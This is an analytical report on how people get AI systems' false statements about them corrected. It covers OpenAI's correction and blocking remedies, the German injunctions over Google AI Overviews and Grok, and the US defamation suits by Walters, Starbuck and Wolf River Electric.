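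OpenAI received 76,626 correction requests worldwide in 2024 and met 75,560 of them (98.6%) in whole or in part, in less than 72 hours on average, according to its *California privacy rights reporting* (2026). It doesn't separate requests about ChatGPT's answers from requests to change account data such as an email address, so the number of false statements about people that it has corrected is unknown. Most of the requests were probably about accounts. The only reason OpenAI gives for refusals is that it could not verify the account, and someone like Hood doesn't need an account. An average of under three days also fits an account update better than a review of evidence about a disputed fact.

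### People who share a name

OpenAI corrects or blocks information only if it can link that information to the person making the request. Brekke's passport proves that her name is Hanne Brekke, but not that a sentence about Hanne Brekke refers to her rather than to another woman of that name. OpenAI told the regulators that it takes shared names into account in its assessment.

People with common names are therefore the most likely to have their requests fail. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and the provincial regulators criticised this gap and noted that OpenAI had given no evidence of how often it manages to match a person to the information. They wrote that a match will often be impossible for deletion requests, which depend on the same check.

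The rule has a reasonable motive, because blocking a common name whenever someone asked would repeat the David Mayer problem many times. As long as the remedy is to block the whole name, OpenAI must either fail the person who complains or block the name for everyone who shares it. Reuben Binns, a computer scientist at Oxford, told The Wall Street Journal that AI companies need some way to make shared names unique. Brekke's profession and city would do much to distinguish her, but a filter that looks only for her name can't use them.

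The same difficulty arises in the training data. In June 2023 someone in the Netherlands asked OpenAI for a copy of all the personal data about them that it had used to train its models. Unhappy with the reply, they complained to the Dutch data protection authority, which passed the case to Ireland's Data Protection Commission. According to the Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025), OpenAI explained that the training data is unstructured text, with nothing that links a passage to an identity and no index like a search engine's. OpenAI said it could look for a specific, verified identifier such as an email address, but that this would not find every passage about the person. It said it had searched for this person's email address and found nothing.

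OpenAI also promised to filter the person's verified data out of future training runs and not to train on content from their account. The Irish authority asked the person to reply if they were dissatisfied, received no reply and closed the case in May 2025, almost 23 months after the original request. The case counts as an amicable resolution. It did not test the right to rectification, because the complaint concerned access to data and an objection to its use.

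A search of this kind would miss the newspaper article about Brekke's supposed suspension, which gives her name and city but would have no reason to include her email address. OpenAI also told the Canadian regulators that searches are difficult because each one requires engineers to adapt a procedure to the company's data by hand, uses a lot of computing power, and risks exposing information about other people with the same name.

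These are good reasons for not running thousands of searches, but it may still be possible to find the article. OpenAI does search for names, since it tells people with common names whether their name occurs in the data. It can't easily tell which Hanne Brekke a passage is about, but the Brekke who complains knows where the false article is and could give OpenAI its web address. The company already excludes whole websites from its training data, so excluding or flagging a single page may be feasible if it records where each text came from.

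### Trained weights and future training runs

The regulators had recommended in a preliminary report that OpenAI either untrain its models on data it had collected without consent or show why it couldn't. OpenAI told them that it can't feasibly remove information from a trained model. Each adjustment to the weights during training depends on all the earlier ones. One article's influence spreads through the weights and mixes with that of everything else, and OpenAI has no record of which text changed which weight.

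The argument is convincing about reversal, since OpenAI can't turn a finished model into the one it would have had without the newspaper article. But Brekke only needs the model to stop claiming that she lost her licence, and further training may achieve that without reversing anything. OpenAI concedes this when it says that it may fine-tune a model to correct an inaccuracy.

For later models, the company filters the data before training. After a valid erasure request, it adds the person's verified information, such as their name, to a blocklist for future training runs. It has also developed a tool that masks phone numbers, home addresses, the names of private individuals and other personal information in the training data without waiting for requests. The tool is meant to keep information about public figures where the public may have an interest in it.

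Masking could prevent a large share of learned errors about private people. If the tool recognises Brekke as a private individual, the next model is trained on a story about an unnamed vet's suspension and learns nothing about her. This scales far better than correction requests because no one has to notice the error or fill in a form. But the tool would also mask her name in the newspaper's correction and in any other text that could have taught the model that her licence is valid. To avoid guessing instead, the next model would have to look up the answer or respond that it lacks the information.

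By contrast, the names of public figures such as politicians stay in the training data, along with any false articles that mention them, so the model can still learn errors about them.

### Blocking a single detail

In 2024 OpenAI told Schrems that it could not block his wrong date of birth without blocking everything about him. By the time of the Canadian findings, it said it could block a single wrong detail and let accurate ones through when people have an interest in reading about a public figure. The regulators called this a positive development. They did not describe how the software recognises the wrong detail, which affects how well the blocking works.

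It is harder to block every mention of a birthday than every mention of a name. The same date can appear as "11 October", as "11/10" or in a sentence about someone who turned 40 last Tuesday, and a list of blocked strings would have to include every version in every language. If ChatGPT is guessing the date, OpenAI would do better to block any date of birth for that person, including the true one.

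Blocking a detail has much better specificity than blocking a name, but it can still block true statements. If OpenAI had used a filter that looked only for "Hood" and "bribery" together, it would also have blocked the sentence "Hood reported the bribery", which is the correction he wanted. To let that sentence through, the filter would have to identify what a sentence claims, and software that does this makes mistakes.

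A block on a detail should persist as well as a block on a name, because both are outside the model. For the same reason, it may not reach other companies' products. Running it should take few resources, but someone still has to review each case and specify what to block. The result is harder for an outsider to check than a name block, which produces an obvious error message. If ChatGPT answers a question about Schrems and leaves out his birthday, he can't tell whether OpenAI blocked the date or the model didn't mention it this time.

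The regulators describe this remedy only for public figures. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and its partners report that OpenAI identifies public figures by their presence on the internet, generally a Wikipedia page. Brekke has no such page. As a vet, she may lose customers if ChatGPT refuses to display her name, so the more precise remedy would help her more than it would help most celebrities, although OpenAI may reason that few people need to read about a private individual.

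### Searching the web before answering

The other new remedy can supply correct information. After a correction request, OpenAI can nudge its models to search the web whenever someone asks about the person, so that the answer draws on current public pages. The company told the regulators that this effectively deals with the risk of inaccurate output. The regulators cite no test of how often the nudge leads to a search or how often the resulting answer is correct.

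There is some evidence that web search can prevent false claims about people. noyb reported that ChatGPT stopped accusing Holmen of murder once it began to search the web for people. But Google's false summary about MacIsaac also drew on web pages. Search replaces errors from the model's memory with the risk of errors in combining information from different pages, and this risk is greatest for people with common names.

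Whether web search helps Brekke depends on what it finds. If the licensing authority has a public register, ChatGPT can report that her licence is valid. If the top result is the old article without its correction, ChatGPT will repeat the false claim with a link that makes it look reliable. The remedy therefore shifts part of the work from OpenAI to the newspaper, and Brekke may have to send the newspaper a second request.

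The nudge has limited generality because it applies only to prompts about the person. When a farmer asks which vets in Bergen may prescribe antibiotics, the question doesn't mention Brekke, so the nudge may not trigger a search. If the model answers from its weights and leaves her out, she still loses the customer. Specificity is good in principle, since the search doesn't change what the model has learned about anyone else, but in practice it depends on the model distinguishing between people with the same name.

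The remedy can keep working after a change of model, as long as OpenAI keeps the instruction and the good page stays online. Answers also improve automatically when a source improves. Every question about the person requires an extra search, but this is a small burden and needs little work from staff. This remedy is the easiest for outsiders to check, because ChatGPT links to the pages it used. Brekke can see whether a search took place and, if the answer is wrong, which page to complain about.

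Web search has a drawback for people who want privacy. When the regulators asked both models the same questions, GPT-4 with web search disclosed more personal information than GPT-3.5 without it. Holmen might prefer an answer with no information about him to an accurate one with links.

### What OpenAI measured and what the regulators accepted

When the regulators asked how accurate ChatGPT's statements about people were, OpenAI had no figure for GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. In its own tests on nine subjects, such as history, mathematics and code, GPT-4 was about 70 to 80% accurate, and GPT-3.5 scored 19 percentage points lower on average. OpenAI also pointed to an outside study that gave ChatGPT an error rate of 3%, but it measured how often models add false statements when they summarise a document, a much easier task than answering questions about a person from memory. In the regulators' own tests,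 ChatGPT falsely linked an academic to a research project and confirmed the claim when asked.

OpenAI has since begun to publish results for questions about people. On PersonQA, a set of questions with publicly available answers, models without web access were right between 15.5% and 70% of the time, with an average of 41%. For GPT-5, the company instead reported error rates, which were 3.7% for biographies written by GPT-5-Thinking without web access and 1.0% with it. The two sets of results are hard to compare because a model that often says "I don't know" can have both low accuracy and a low error rate. If the GPT-5 rates refer to single claims and errors are independent, a biography with 30 claims still has a 68% chance of containing at least one error at the higher rate and a 26% chance at the lower one.

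Both kinds of test use people about whom reliable public information exists. They reveal little about Brekke, and they don't measure the effect of correction requests. To measure that, OpenAI would have to test whether false claims came back after it had granted people's requests.

All four regulators found that OpenAI had failed to give people an adequate way to correct information about themselves in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. But they were more sympathetic than the European task force, which had refused to accept technical impossibility as an excuse. They agreed that it may be almost impossible to guarantee that a known error never reappears, and that a block may sometimes be the only practical alternative to a correction.

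The federal commissioner concluded that web search, together with OpenAI's other measures, now gives people an adequate way to correct ChatGPT's answers. It declared this part of the complaint "well-founded and conditionally resolved", meaning that the complaint was justified but OpenAI's changes and promises were enough to settle it. Quebec's regulator reached the same result on individual rights. It made no finding on accuracy, because Quebec law requires accuracy only when an organisation uses the information for a decision about the person. The federal commissioner's conclusion on correction rests largely on OpenAI's description of what its tools can do. A demonstration on even a few dozen real requests would have made that conclusion much stronger.

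The regulators in British Columbia and Alberta considered the matter unresolved because their laws set stricter conditions for consent. Both held that OpenAI had not obtained valid consent for the personal data it collected from the web, and could not obtain it. Quebec's regulator also left consent unresolved, as well as how long OpenAI keeps data. A company can therefore have an acceptable procedure for correcting its answers about Brekke even if it had no right to train on the article about her.

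OpenAI disagreed with the findings and said it already complied in most respects, but it made several commitments. It agreed to publish a blog post for Canadian users with a link to *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?*, a help page that warns of false facts and invented quotations. A spokesperson told Narcity that OpenAI has done this. The company will also make exported account data easier to read, tell people who export their data how to challenge its accuracy, and test a rule that stops its models from giving the names and birth dates of public figures' young relatives. It must report to the regulators every quarter until it has met all its commitments. None of the commitments requires OpenAI to count how many people ask it to correct a false statement, how many it turns away because their name is common, or how often a corrected statement returns.

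## Court orders in Munich and Hamburg against Google and xAI

A German court can order a company not to repeat a false statement and fine it for each violation. Courts in Munich and Hamburg have granted such injunctions over answers from Google's AI Overviews and from Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X. The plaintiffs in these two cases asked only for injunctions, whereas American plaintiffs such as Mark Walters have sued for damages.

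The Munich case began on 20 January 2026 with a Google search for Verlagshaus24, a publishing house's online shop, and the German word for "scam". Google's autocomplete suggested that word after the shop's name. The AI Overview began with "Yes", described the shop as known for dubious business practices and advised readers how to resist its demands for money. A second search on 26 January produced a different text, which also began with "Yes" and added that people had received unexpected bills for "premium gold packages" after phone calls that many could not remember.

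On 2 February a lawyer for the publishing house and its subsidiary wrote to Google by letter and email, demanding that it stop and sign an undertaking to pay a penalty for any repeat. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that email address and pointed to an online form, so the publishers submitted the complaint again. On 10 February a search still returned an overview with much the same content. Google asked for more information on 24 February. The court heard the case on 23 April and granted most of the injunction on 28 May, 115 days after the first complaint.

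By then Google's overviews had begun to distinguish the publisher from the dubious firm. LG München I does not say when this changed, and Google attributed it to a revision through machine learning. The publishers therefore had a correct answer before the judgment, but it is unclear whether their complaint led to the correction.

### How the system merged separate businesses

The overview of 26 January stated that Verlagshaus24 was "also known as" another firm with a similar name. The court traced the claim about premium gold packages to the overview's first cited source, a law firm's warning that never mentions the publishers. Google's system had apparently found a page about one business and applied its contents to another.

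The first overview also contained the accusation that the company often changed its name to avoid being identified, probably because the system had treated several businesses as one and their separate names as aliases.

Some of the other allegations may have come from pages about the right company. Google submitted customer reviews complaining of undelivered subscriptions and unfriendly service at the publishing house. The overviews seem to have mixed these complaints with the warning about someone else. If so, this was an assembled error, and asking a website to correct its text would probably have achieved nothing.

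The error also persisted across three differently worded overviews over three weeks, perhaps because the search kept returning the same pages. An error assembled from search results can therefore be as stable as one learned in training, even if the model's weights contain nothing false about the company.

### Why the court treated the overview as Google's own statement

German courts have long held that a search engine operator that merely lists other people's pages is liable only if someone notifies it of an obvious violation and it fails to act. Google relied on this rule, arguing that the overview only presented information from third parties and that the publishers' complaint had not revealed an obvious violation.

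The court rejected this defence for several reasons. The overview had its own wording and structure, with an opening "Yes", headings that none of the sources used, and advice on what to do. Google had introduced the system and was the only party with influence over its algorithms. Most importantly, in the court's view, the overview contained claims that none of the linked pages made. The old rule would also have left the publishers without a remedy against any falsehood that wasn't obvious, because they could not sue the owners of the linked websites, who had never made the claims.

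The court also explained why search engines' privilege did not extend to overviews. The Federal Court of Justice had granted the privilege in 2018 because people cannot use the internet without search engines. Overviews are not essential in this way, since the links already make the mass of information manageable.

At the hearing, Google argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court replied that under press law, a newspaper is liable for a false front-page headline that is understandable by itself, even if the article inside corrects it, because many people read only the front page. The court added that overviews would lose much of their use if readers had to check every link.

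The argument about missing sources is the strongest of the three, but it would not help Brekke if an overview accurately summarised the newspaper's false article. She could also sue the newspaper, so she would still have a remedy. Only the argument from wording and structure remains. The Munich court accepted it for allegations that might have come from customer reviews, because Google's system had reworded them.

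Other courts may be less strict with an overview that follows its sources. Four days after the Munich judgment, LG Berlin II (2026) decided a case about overviews that pointed users to cheap imitations of branded perfumes. According to SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026), the court found that Google was not using the brands in its own advertising, partly because a linked search result supported each statement. The case concerned trademark law, so the two decisions are compatible. The law firm Grünecker prefers the Berlin approach and warns in *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) that treating every generated answer as the provider's own could encourage overly restrictive moderation.

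The Munich court considered that a provider's duty to check an overview might arise only once someone reports it, but did not limit that duty to obvious violations. Google could have compared the overview with its sources and, in the court's view, failed to do so even after the publishers complained.

Such a comparison does not require anyone to know the truth about the publishers. A reviewer only has to notice that the cited warning never mentions them, and software could probably do much of this checking. The method could therefore handle many requests without a central fact-checker. But it detects only claims that the sources don't support, so it would not catch an overview that repeated the newspaper's story about Brekke.

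### Who had to prove what

OpenAI's form requires the person complaining to show that a statement is wrong. German law reverses this for factual claims that damage a reputation, so Google had to show that the publishers ignored letters, kept demanding money from customers who had already paid, and failed to unlock digital content. It could not, because anonymous reviews did not establish that the complaints in them were true. The publishers submitted an affidavit that they had no connection with the other businesses, which PPC Land reports came from the German publishers' and booksellers' association.

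The court classed the claim that the shop was known for dubious practices as an opinion, which German law protects even when it is harsh or poorly reasoned. The court still ruled against this one because it rested on the false connection. It also took into account that an algorithm had generated the claim and that it did not express anyone's conviction.

The publishers lost on two points. They had objected to the claim that they worked with a debt collection company, but the court did not consider it damaging enough to shift the burden of proof to Google, and the affidavit did not address it. They also wanted to ban the statement that they sold subscriptions in a dubious way and collected debts. The court found no such statement in either overview and refused to forbid a conclusion that readers might draw for themselves. This is puzzling, because the first overview, as reproduced in the judgment,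 ends with a warning about a "scheme" of selling subscriptions this way and collecting debts. Perhaps the court thought the sentence described the scheme and not the publishers.

Because the provider bears the burden of proof, the court avoids much of the fact-checking, but an injunction doesn't necessarily show that the statement was false. If the provider offers no evidence, the court treats the statement as untrue for the purposes of the case. A provider that doesn't think a case is worth defending could therefore be barred from repeating a true statement.

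### Grok's claim about Campact

In the Hamburg case, the provider offered no evidence. On 6 August 2025, Grok replied to a user on X with a list of German organisations it described as heavily dependent on state funding. Grok included Campact, an association that runs political campaigns, and said a large share of its money came from the federal government. Campact denied receiving any state money, directly or indirectly. heise online's *LG Hamburg* reports that Campact is funded by private donations.

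LG Hamburg (2025) issued an injunction on 23 September, 48 days after the post and without a hearing, because the post was still online. xAI had a chance to respond but submitted nothing about the funding. The court held that xAI had adopted Grok's statements by presenting them on its account, and that machine authorship was no defence. It noted that Grok described its statements as based on facts, so users would give them particular weight.

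Grok's post cited a television news programme and parliamentary reports but did not link to them, so it is unclear whether the error came from training, a guess or a misreading of something Grok had just retrieved. The court did not need to determine which.

When heise online tested Grok after the order, the chatbot correctly answered that taxes do not fund Campact and added that misinformation on the subject was circulating. When asked about the order, it said that it adjusted its responses to comply with the law. That reply is weak evidence that xAI changed anything, since a model can produce such a sentence without information about what its operator did. If Grok searched the web, it may have found news reports about the injunction, in which case coverage of the lawsuit would have corrected the answer.

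The injunction was provisional, and heise online reported that the main proceedings were still pending. The law firm Hogan Lovells lists no later decision on its page *Campact v. XAI*.

### Which rewordings count as a repeat

Under the core theory (*Kerntheorie*), German courts apply an injunction to the original statement and to any variation that leaves the core of its meaning unchanged. A ban on the exact wording alone would be almost useless against a language model, which rarely produces the same paragraph twice. Because the fine for violating an injunction is partly a punishment, a court cannot impose it for an allegation that the original case did not cover, even if that allegation is unfair.

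The Munich injunction lists eight claims about the publishing house and seven about its subsidiary, and refers to images of the overviews for context. One is that the publishers lure customers into subscription traps. If a new overview stated that people "end up paying for magazines they never knowingly ordered" from Verlagshaus24, the core of the claim would probably be the same. A claim that the shop writes its own reviews would be new, and the publishers would need another injunction. A report that some customers find it hard to cancel falls between these two cases, and it may be true.

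The Hamburg court took Grok's post to mean that Campact receives state funding for its activities. The statement "Taxpayers finance Campact" would therefore almost certainly violate the injunction, while a claim that a foreign government finances Campact would not.

Google objected that the Munich injunction was too vague because it did not specify the search terms. The court replied that the wording of the overviews defined the ban well enough. If the same claims appeared in reply to "Is Verlagshaus24 reliable?", Google could hardly defend itself by saying that the query did not include the word "scam". The court also refused to limit the injunction to Germany.

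Under the core theory, Google therefore cannot comply just by blocking a list of strings. If it is to keep showing overviews about the publishers, it needs either software that recognises what a sentence means or a system that no longer confuses the companies.

### Noticing a repeat and paying for it

Google argued that the danger of a repeat had passed because its revised system had stopped showing the disputed texts. The court disagreed because Overviews vary and, even by Google's own account, nobody could rule out that the algorithms would produce the old claims again. A binding promise to pay a penalty if the claims reappeared would have removed the danger in the legal sense, but Google had not given one. Changing a system therefore does not end a provider's liability unless the provider also makes such a promise.

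The injunction does not require Google to look for repeats and report them, so in practice the publishers have to notice a repeat, keep proof of it and ask the court for a fine. They need to keep proof because an overview can disappear with the next search. Google did not concede that the January overviews had appeared, and the publishers relied on emails with copies attached and a printout of a results page. Campact had an easier task because Grok's exchange with the user was publicly accessible on X, according to Hogan Lovells. A false answer in a private chat leaves no public record for the person concerned to find. Even a publisher that repeats the search every week sees only a small sample of the answers that customers get.

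The €250,000 is a maximum for each violation, and courts usually start much lower. A fine also requires fault, so Google could avoid one by showing that it had taken every reasonable precaution. The money goes to the state, so the publishers have no financial reason to keep searching.

Suppose that people search for Verlagshaus24 5,000 times a month and that one overview in 10,000 repeats a banned claim. The claim would then be repeated once every two months, and if the publishers discovered one repeat in 20, they could ask for a fine about once every 40 months. A fine of €10,000 would cost Google an average of €250 a month, and the maximum fine of €250,000 would cost €6,250 a month. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had revenue of about $350 billion in 2024, so it takes in €250,000 in less than half a minute.

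These sums would not pay for much engineering, but Google can comply more cheaply by not showing overviews for searches that mention the publishers. According to heise online's *Lawsuit against Google AI*, the company already shows them for less than one percent of searches on some sensitive topics, such as medicine and finance. An overview that explains the difference between the companies would serve the publishers better, but it might go wrong again, while a missing overview cannot violate the injunction. The threat of a fine therefore gives Google a reason to remove overviews rather than correct them, much as the threat of a lawsuit apparently led OpenAI to block Brian Hood's name.

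Fines would matter more if thousands of people held injunctions, but getting one requires a lawyer and at least several weeks. The Hamburg court set the value of Campact's case at €10,000. Court costs and standard lawyers' fees in Germany depend on this value, so an association or a business could afford a similar case, but it would still take someone like Brekke a lot of effort over one sentence.

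### Google's appeal and the other German cases

Google announced on 12 June 2026 that it would appeal, describing the case as one about "specific and narrow errors" (Reuters, *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable*, 2026). *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) reports that the company also pointed to its investment in the quality of overviews and maintained that the vast majority provide accurate information. Both points may be true, but neither addresses the court's objection that Google failed to check the overview after a complaint. No ruling on the appeal has been reported, and the injunction applies in the meantime.

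The Munich dispute cannot reach the Federal Court of Justice as an injunction case, because German procedure ends such cases at the regional appeal court. A case from the appeal court in Hamm may get there first. Vetrugno writes in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that the Hamm court based similar liability on unfair-competition law in May 2026 and allowed an appeal to the Federal Court.

An earlier case in Frankfurt concerned an alleged error about a medical procedure rather than a named person or company. A group of doctors complained that a Google overview misdescribed an operation for penis enlargement. They argued that Google was abusing its market power and that they were losing visitors as a result. On 10 September 2025 the court accepted that false overviews could unreasonably obstruct a business, but rejected the application and left open whether the text was Google's own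 statement. heise online reports that the court considered the error too minor in context, while PPC Land reports that the overview was not false. On either account, competition law is a poor tool for correcting individual facts, because the complainant has to prove harm to competition as well as the error.

### A banned statement or a corrected belief

Both injunctions forbid certain statements but do not require the companies to replace them with true ones, and neither court asked what the models' weights contained. Google can comply by fixing its retrieval, installing a filter or leaving the publishers out of its overviews. xAI can comply by training Grok on Campact's accounts or by stopping it from discussing the association's finances.

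This matters when a false belief affects an answer without being stated in it, as when the farmer's list of vets omits Brekke. If Google's system omitted the Munich publishers from a list of reliable booksellers because it still associated them with a scam, Google would not have made a forbidden statement.

In other respects an injunction does better than many technical repairs. It covers new wordings of a false claim, which a simple filter misses. It is also quite specific, so Google can still report genuine complaints about the publishers and warn people about the other businesses. And because it binds the company rather than a particular model, it still applies when Google releases a new version.

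The order applies only to the defendant. If another company's search assistant retrieves the same law firm's warning and makes the same mistake, the publishers have to start over with a new letter.

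## American defamation claims after notice: Walters, Starbuck and Wolf River

In the United States, a plaintiff who wants damages for a false statement usually has to prove that the defendant was at fault. A private person generally has to prove only negligence, meaning that the defendant took less care than a reasonable publisher would have. A public figure must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, even if the defendant felt no hostility.

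A correction request can supply that knowledge. OpenAI can't know in advance that ChatGPT will invent an embezzlement charge against a particular radio host, but it can know once he writes in with proof. The timing also helps the person who complains, because a chatbot produces the claim again for the next user who asks, and a letter about one answer arrives before the next is given. A newspaper has usually printed its story before anyone objects, so what it learns later reveals little about what it knew when it went to press.

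No one has yet won damages on this theory in the best-known cases. In an overview published by the Taiwanese site yam News (2026), a seller of reputation services checked five disputes up to 15 November 2026 and found no award in any of them.

### Walters sued without asking for a correction

In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT falsely said the suit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzling the group's money. Riehl, who sat on the foundation's board, worked out within 90 minutes that ChatGPT had made up the accusation.

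A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI on 19 May 2025, before trial. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, identifies three independent grounds for the ruling. One was that a reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the answer as fact. He had seen ChatGPT produce fiction before and had read its warnings, and the lawsuit he asked about was more recent than the model's training data.

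Walters also failed to prove fault. He argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT at all, knowing that it would make things up. The court replied that this would be strict liability, under which a developer would have to pay for every damaging error, however careful it had been. According to the extracts in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* on Eric Goldman's blog, Walters offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher would have done and didn't rebut OpenAI's expert, who called the company's efforts to avoid errors industry-leading. The court treated Walters as a public figure, so he would also have had to prove actual malice.

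The last ground was damages, and Walters conceded that he had suffered none. He could not get punitive damages because, as the ABA Journal reports, he had never requested a correction or retraction. A request would have removed that obstacle, but it would not have proved that OpenAI knew about the error when ChatGPT answered Riehl. Walters would have needed a second false answer, given after his request, to prove knowledge that way.

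### Starbuck's complaints to Meta and Google

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist who campaigns against companies' diversity programmes, alleges that he did give notice. He first sued Meta, in April 2025, claiming that its chatbot had falsely placed him at the US Capitol riot of 6 January 2021. yam News reports that they settled in August for an undisclosed sum and that Starbuck became an adviser to Meta on political bias and hallucinations. The settlement left no ruling for others to rely on, and few people who complain about a chatbot are likely to be offered a similar role.

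He sued Google on 22 October 2025. Starbuck (2025), in *Complaint*, alleges the following sequence.

| Date | Alleged event |
|---|---|
| December 2023 | Bard, Google's first chatbot, links him to the white supremacist Richard Spencer and cites articles that don't exist. He complains on X, tagging Google and its chief executive, and emails a Google employee who has contacted him. |
| February 2024 | Google merges Bard into Gemini. He complains on X again. The employee writes that she could not help and has resigned. |
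| 31 July and 12 August 2025 | His lawyers send Google formal letters. |
| 14 to 21 August 2025 | Gemma, another Google model, claims that several women have accused him of sexual assault and that he was at the Capitol riot. |
| 26 August to 9 October 2025 | Gemini produces similar claims and adds a conviction for assault. |
| 17 October 2025 | A Google AI product claims that he shot a man in a dispute over a parking space. |

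Google's spokesperson said the suit mostly concerned Bard hallucinations the company had dealt with in 2023, according to PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*. But in the complaint, Starbuck sues over 22 statements, all from August to October 2025, and attributes none of them to Bard.

Google argued in court that Starbuck had deliberately misused its tools to make them hallucinate and had not named anyone who was misled. Brittain (2025), in *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer's AI defamation lawsuit*, quotes his lawyer calling this "equal parts rank falsehood and victim blaming". Google's claim of misuse may be true of some of the answers. The complaint describes few of the questions, and one of those was how many victims Starbuck had, which presupposes that he had some. But he also alleges that a woman asked him whether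 the accusations were true after a member of her mothers' group had looked up a Google biography of him.

### The Delaware ruling on notice

On 24 July 2026 Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026). At this stage a Delaware court assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether he could possibly win, so the ruling does not establish what Google's models produced or what the company knew.

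Both lawyers' letters predate all 22 statements. Neither side gave the letters to the court, so Adams didn't know which falsehoods they listed. She considered it possible that the letters covered the same claims, that they reached the people responsible for the models' output, and that those people could have acted but did nothing. That would be evidence of actual malice.

Google objected that the letters had gone to its legal department. American law requires a plaintiff to show that the particular people responsible for a publication had the guilty knowledge, not just that the company received a letter. Adams would not assume that those people excluded Google's lawyers. If the objection succeeds later, AI companies will have a reason to keep complaints away from their engineers, but a system of correction requests needs complaints to reach them.

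Google also argued that Starbuck should have explained how it could have fixed the problem. Adams knew of no binding case that required this in a complaint, but the question will probably come up again. A company can't be reckless for failing to do the impossible. But it can always stop answering questions about a person, so it will struggle to argue that it had no way to stop the false statements.

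Some much weaker allegations also survived. Gemini allegedly generated statements that it had given false information about Starbuck to 2,843,917 users and that Google had designed it to harm political opponents. Adams would not rule out that this was true. Such output is almost no evidence of either claim, because a model that fabricates accusers can also fabricate a user count or a motive. In one example from Starbuck's complaint, Bard generated a statement that Google had apologised to him, which he says it never did.

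Adams distinguished Walters's case mainly because the Georgia court decided it after both sides had gathered evidence, including about the warnings Riehl saw, whereas Google's warnings were not yet in evidence in Delaware. Walters also had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known the answer would be false, while Starbuck alleges that he had told Google. Starbuck must eventually prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than usual in civil cases.

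### Old complaints and new models

Starbuck's allegations also show why persistence is hard to define. The false claims changed between 2023 and 2025, and also from week to week. On 21 August the alleged accuser was a Brittany McPhail, and on 26 August a Heather Montgomery. In September an "Emily" complained of advances during a recording session, and in October an "Emily" described an assault after a political event. This variation suggests guessed errors. The Capitol claim was steadier and may have been a model belief. Starbuck reports it from Gemma or Gemini on five days between 15 August and 9 September, and he also accused Meta's chatbot of making it.

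None of the 22 statements repeats the claim linking Starbuck to Richard Spencer, so Google may have fixed exactly what he reported in 2023 and still left him worse off. As with the guessed birthdays, a model can still produce a different false answer after one is blocked.

Adams allowed the 2023 complaints about Bard to count as possible evidence about the later products, partly because Google had merged Bard into Gemini and the two might share a "defamatory design". This reasoning is technically doubtful, because two models can have the same name and entirely different weights. Gemma is also a separate family of models, although both the complaint and the opinion describe it as powered by Gemini. The better reason to count the old complaints is that Google received them and would still know about them after training a new model.

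A provider could keep a list of reported falsehoods and test each new model on them before release. Asking 20 questions about each of 10,000 complainants, ten times per question, would produce two million answers, a small job for a company whose chatbot had more than 400 million monthly users in 2025. Some of the questions would have to be open, such as whether Starbuck has a criminal record, to catch new falsehoods as well as old ones.

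An injunction might not cover new false claims. Starbuck wants Google to ensure that its AI doesn't repeat any statement that the court finds defamatory. The Superior Court can't order this as things stand, so after trial he plans to ask for a transfer to Delaware's Court of Chancery or for special powers for the judge. Even then, the order would have to be narrowly tailored to what the court had decided. A ban on the Heather Montgomery story might not cover a story about another fictional accuser, whereas the German courts' core theory would at least extend a ban to rewordings of the same story.

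### Gemma and the copies Google can't reach

Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee raised Starbuck's case at a Senate hearing on 29 October 2025. The next day Blackburn (2025) wrote to Google's chief executive about a false answer that Google's Gemma model had given about her. When asked whether anyone had accused her of rape, the model had generated fictitious allegations by a state trooper, given the wrong year for her campaign and supplied links to news articles that did not exist. She demanded that Google remove the defamatory material from the model and prevent similar output.

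On 31 October Google announced that it was withdrawing Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models. According to VentureBeat's *Developers beware Google's Gemma model controversy exposes model lifecycle*, Google said that Gemma was for developers and researchers, and that other people had been using it to ask factual questions. Google acted within a day of a senator's letter, but more than 22 months after Starbuck's first complaint. The withdrawal did not correct the model, which developers could still use through Google's API.

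They could also download Gemma's weights, a file that anyone can copy and run on their own computer without connecting to Google. In a second letter, on 19 November, Blackburn objected that developers had already put the weights into hundreds of other applications. She said more than 200 million people had downloaded the model, though that figure may count downloads rather than people.

Google can publish a corrected version of such a model, but it can't make anyone install it. It also can't add an output filter to somebody else's application or get that application to search the web. Many developers train their copies further, so a repair made for the original may not work on theirs. A person in Blackburn's position would have to find every operator and send each one a request, and she would have no way to find a copy running on a private laptop.

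Notice to Google therefore has limited effect here. It could count against Google if the company keeps offering the model or releases a successor with the same fault, but it does not inform the unknown developer whose application repeats the story.

Blackburn's demand to remove the material also assumes that Gemma stored it, but the wrong year and the dead links suggest that the model was guessing. Gemma models are small (the smallest has 270 million parameters), and small models memorise fewer facts about people. Training a model to abstain could reduce such guesses, but the developer has to do it before releasing the weights. Blackburn reported that Gemini did not invent a crime when asked the same question, and concluded that Google already knew how to prevent such answers.

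### Wolf River Electric

Wolf River Electric, which sells solar panels in Minnesota, has perhaps the strongest American claim. In late 2024 it noticed that customers were cancelling contracts. Former customers said they had learned from Google searches that the state's attorney general had sued the company over deceptive sales practices. The attorney general had never sued it. Wolf River sued Google on 11 March 2025, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*. It alleges that none of the sources cited in Google's AI Overview contained the claim, which is similar to what the Munich court found in the two publishers' case.

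Unlike Walters, Wolf River can point to lost business. It alleges that one customer cancelled a $150,000 contract because of the overview, even after the chief executive had explained that it was false. It put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million and later estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) describes the case as considerably stronger than earlier ones because of these losses and because the company doesn't appear to be a public figure. If it isn't one, it may need to prove only negligence.

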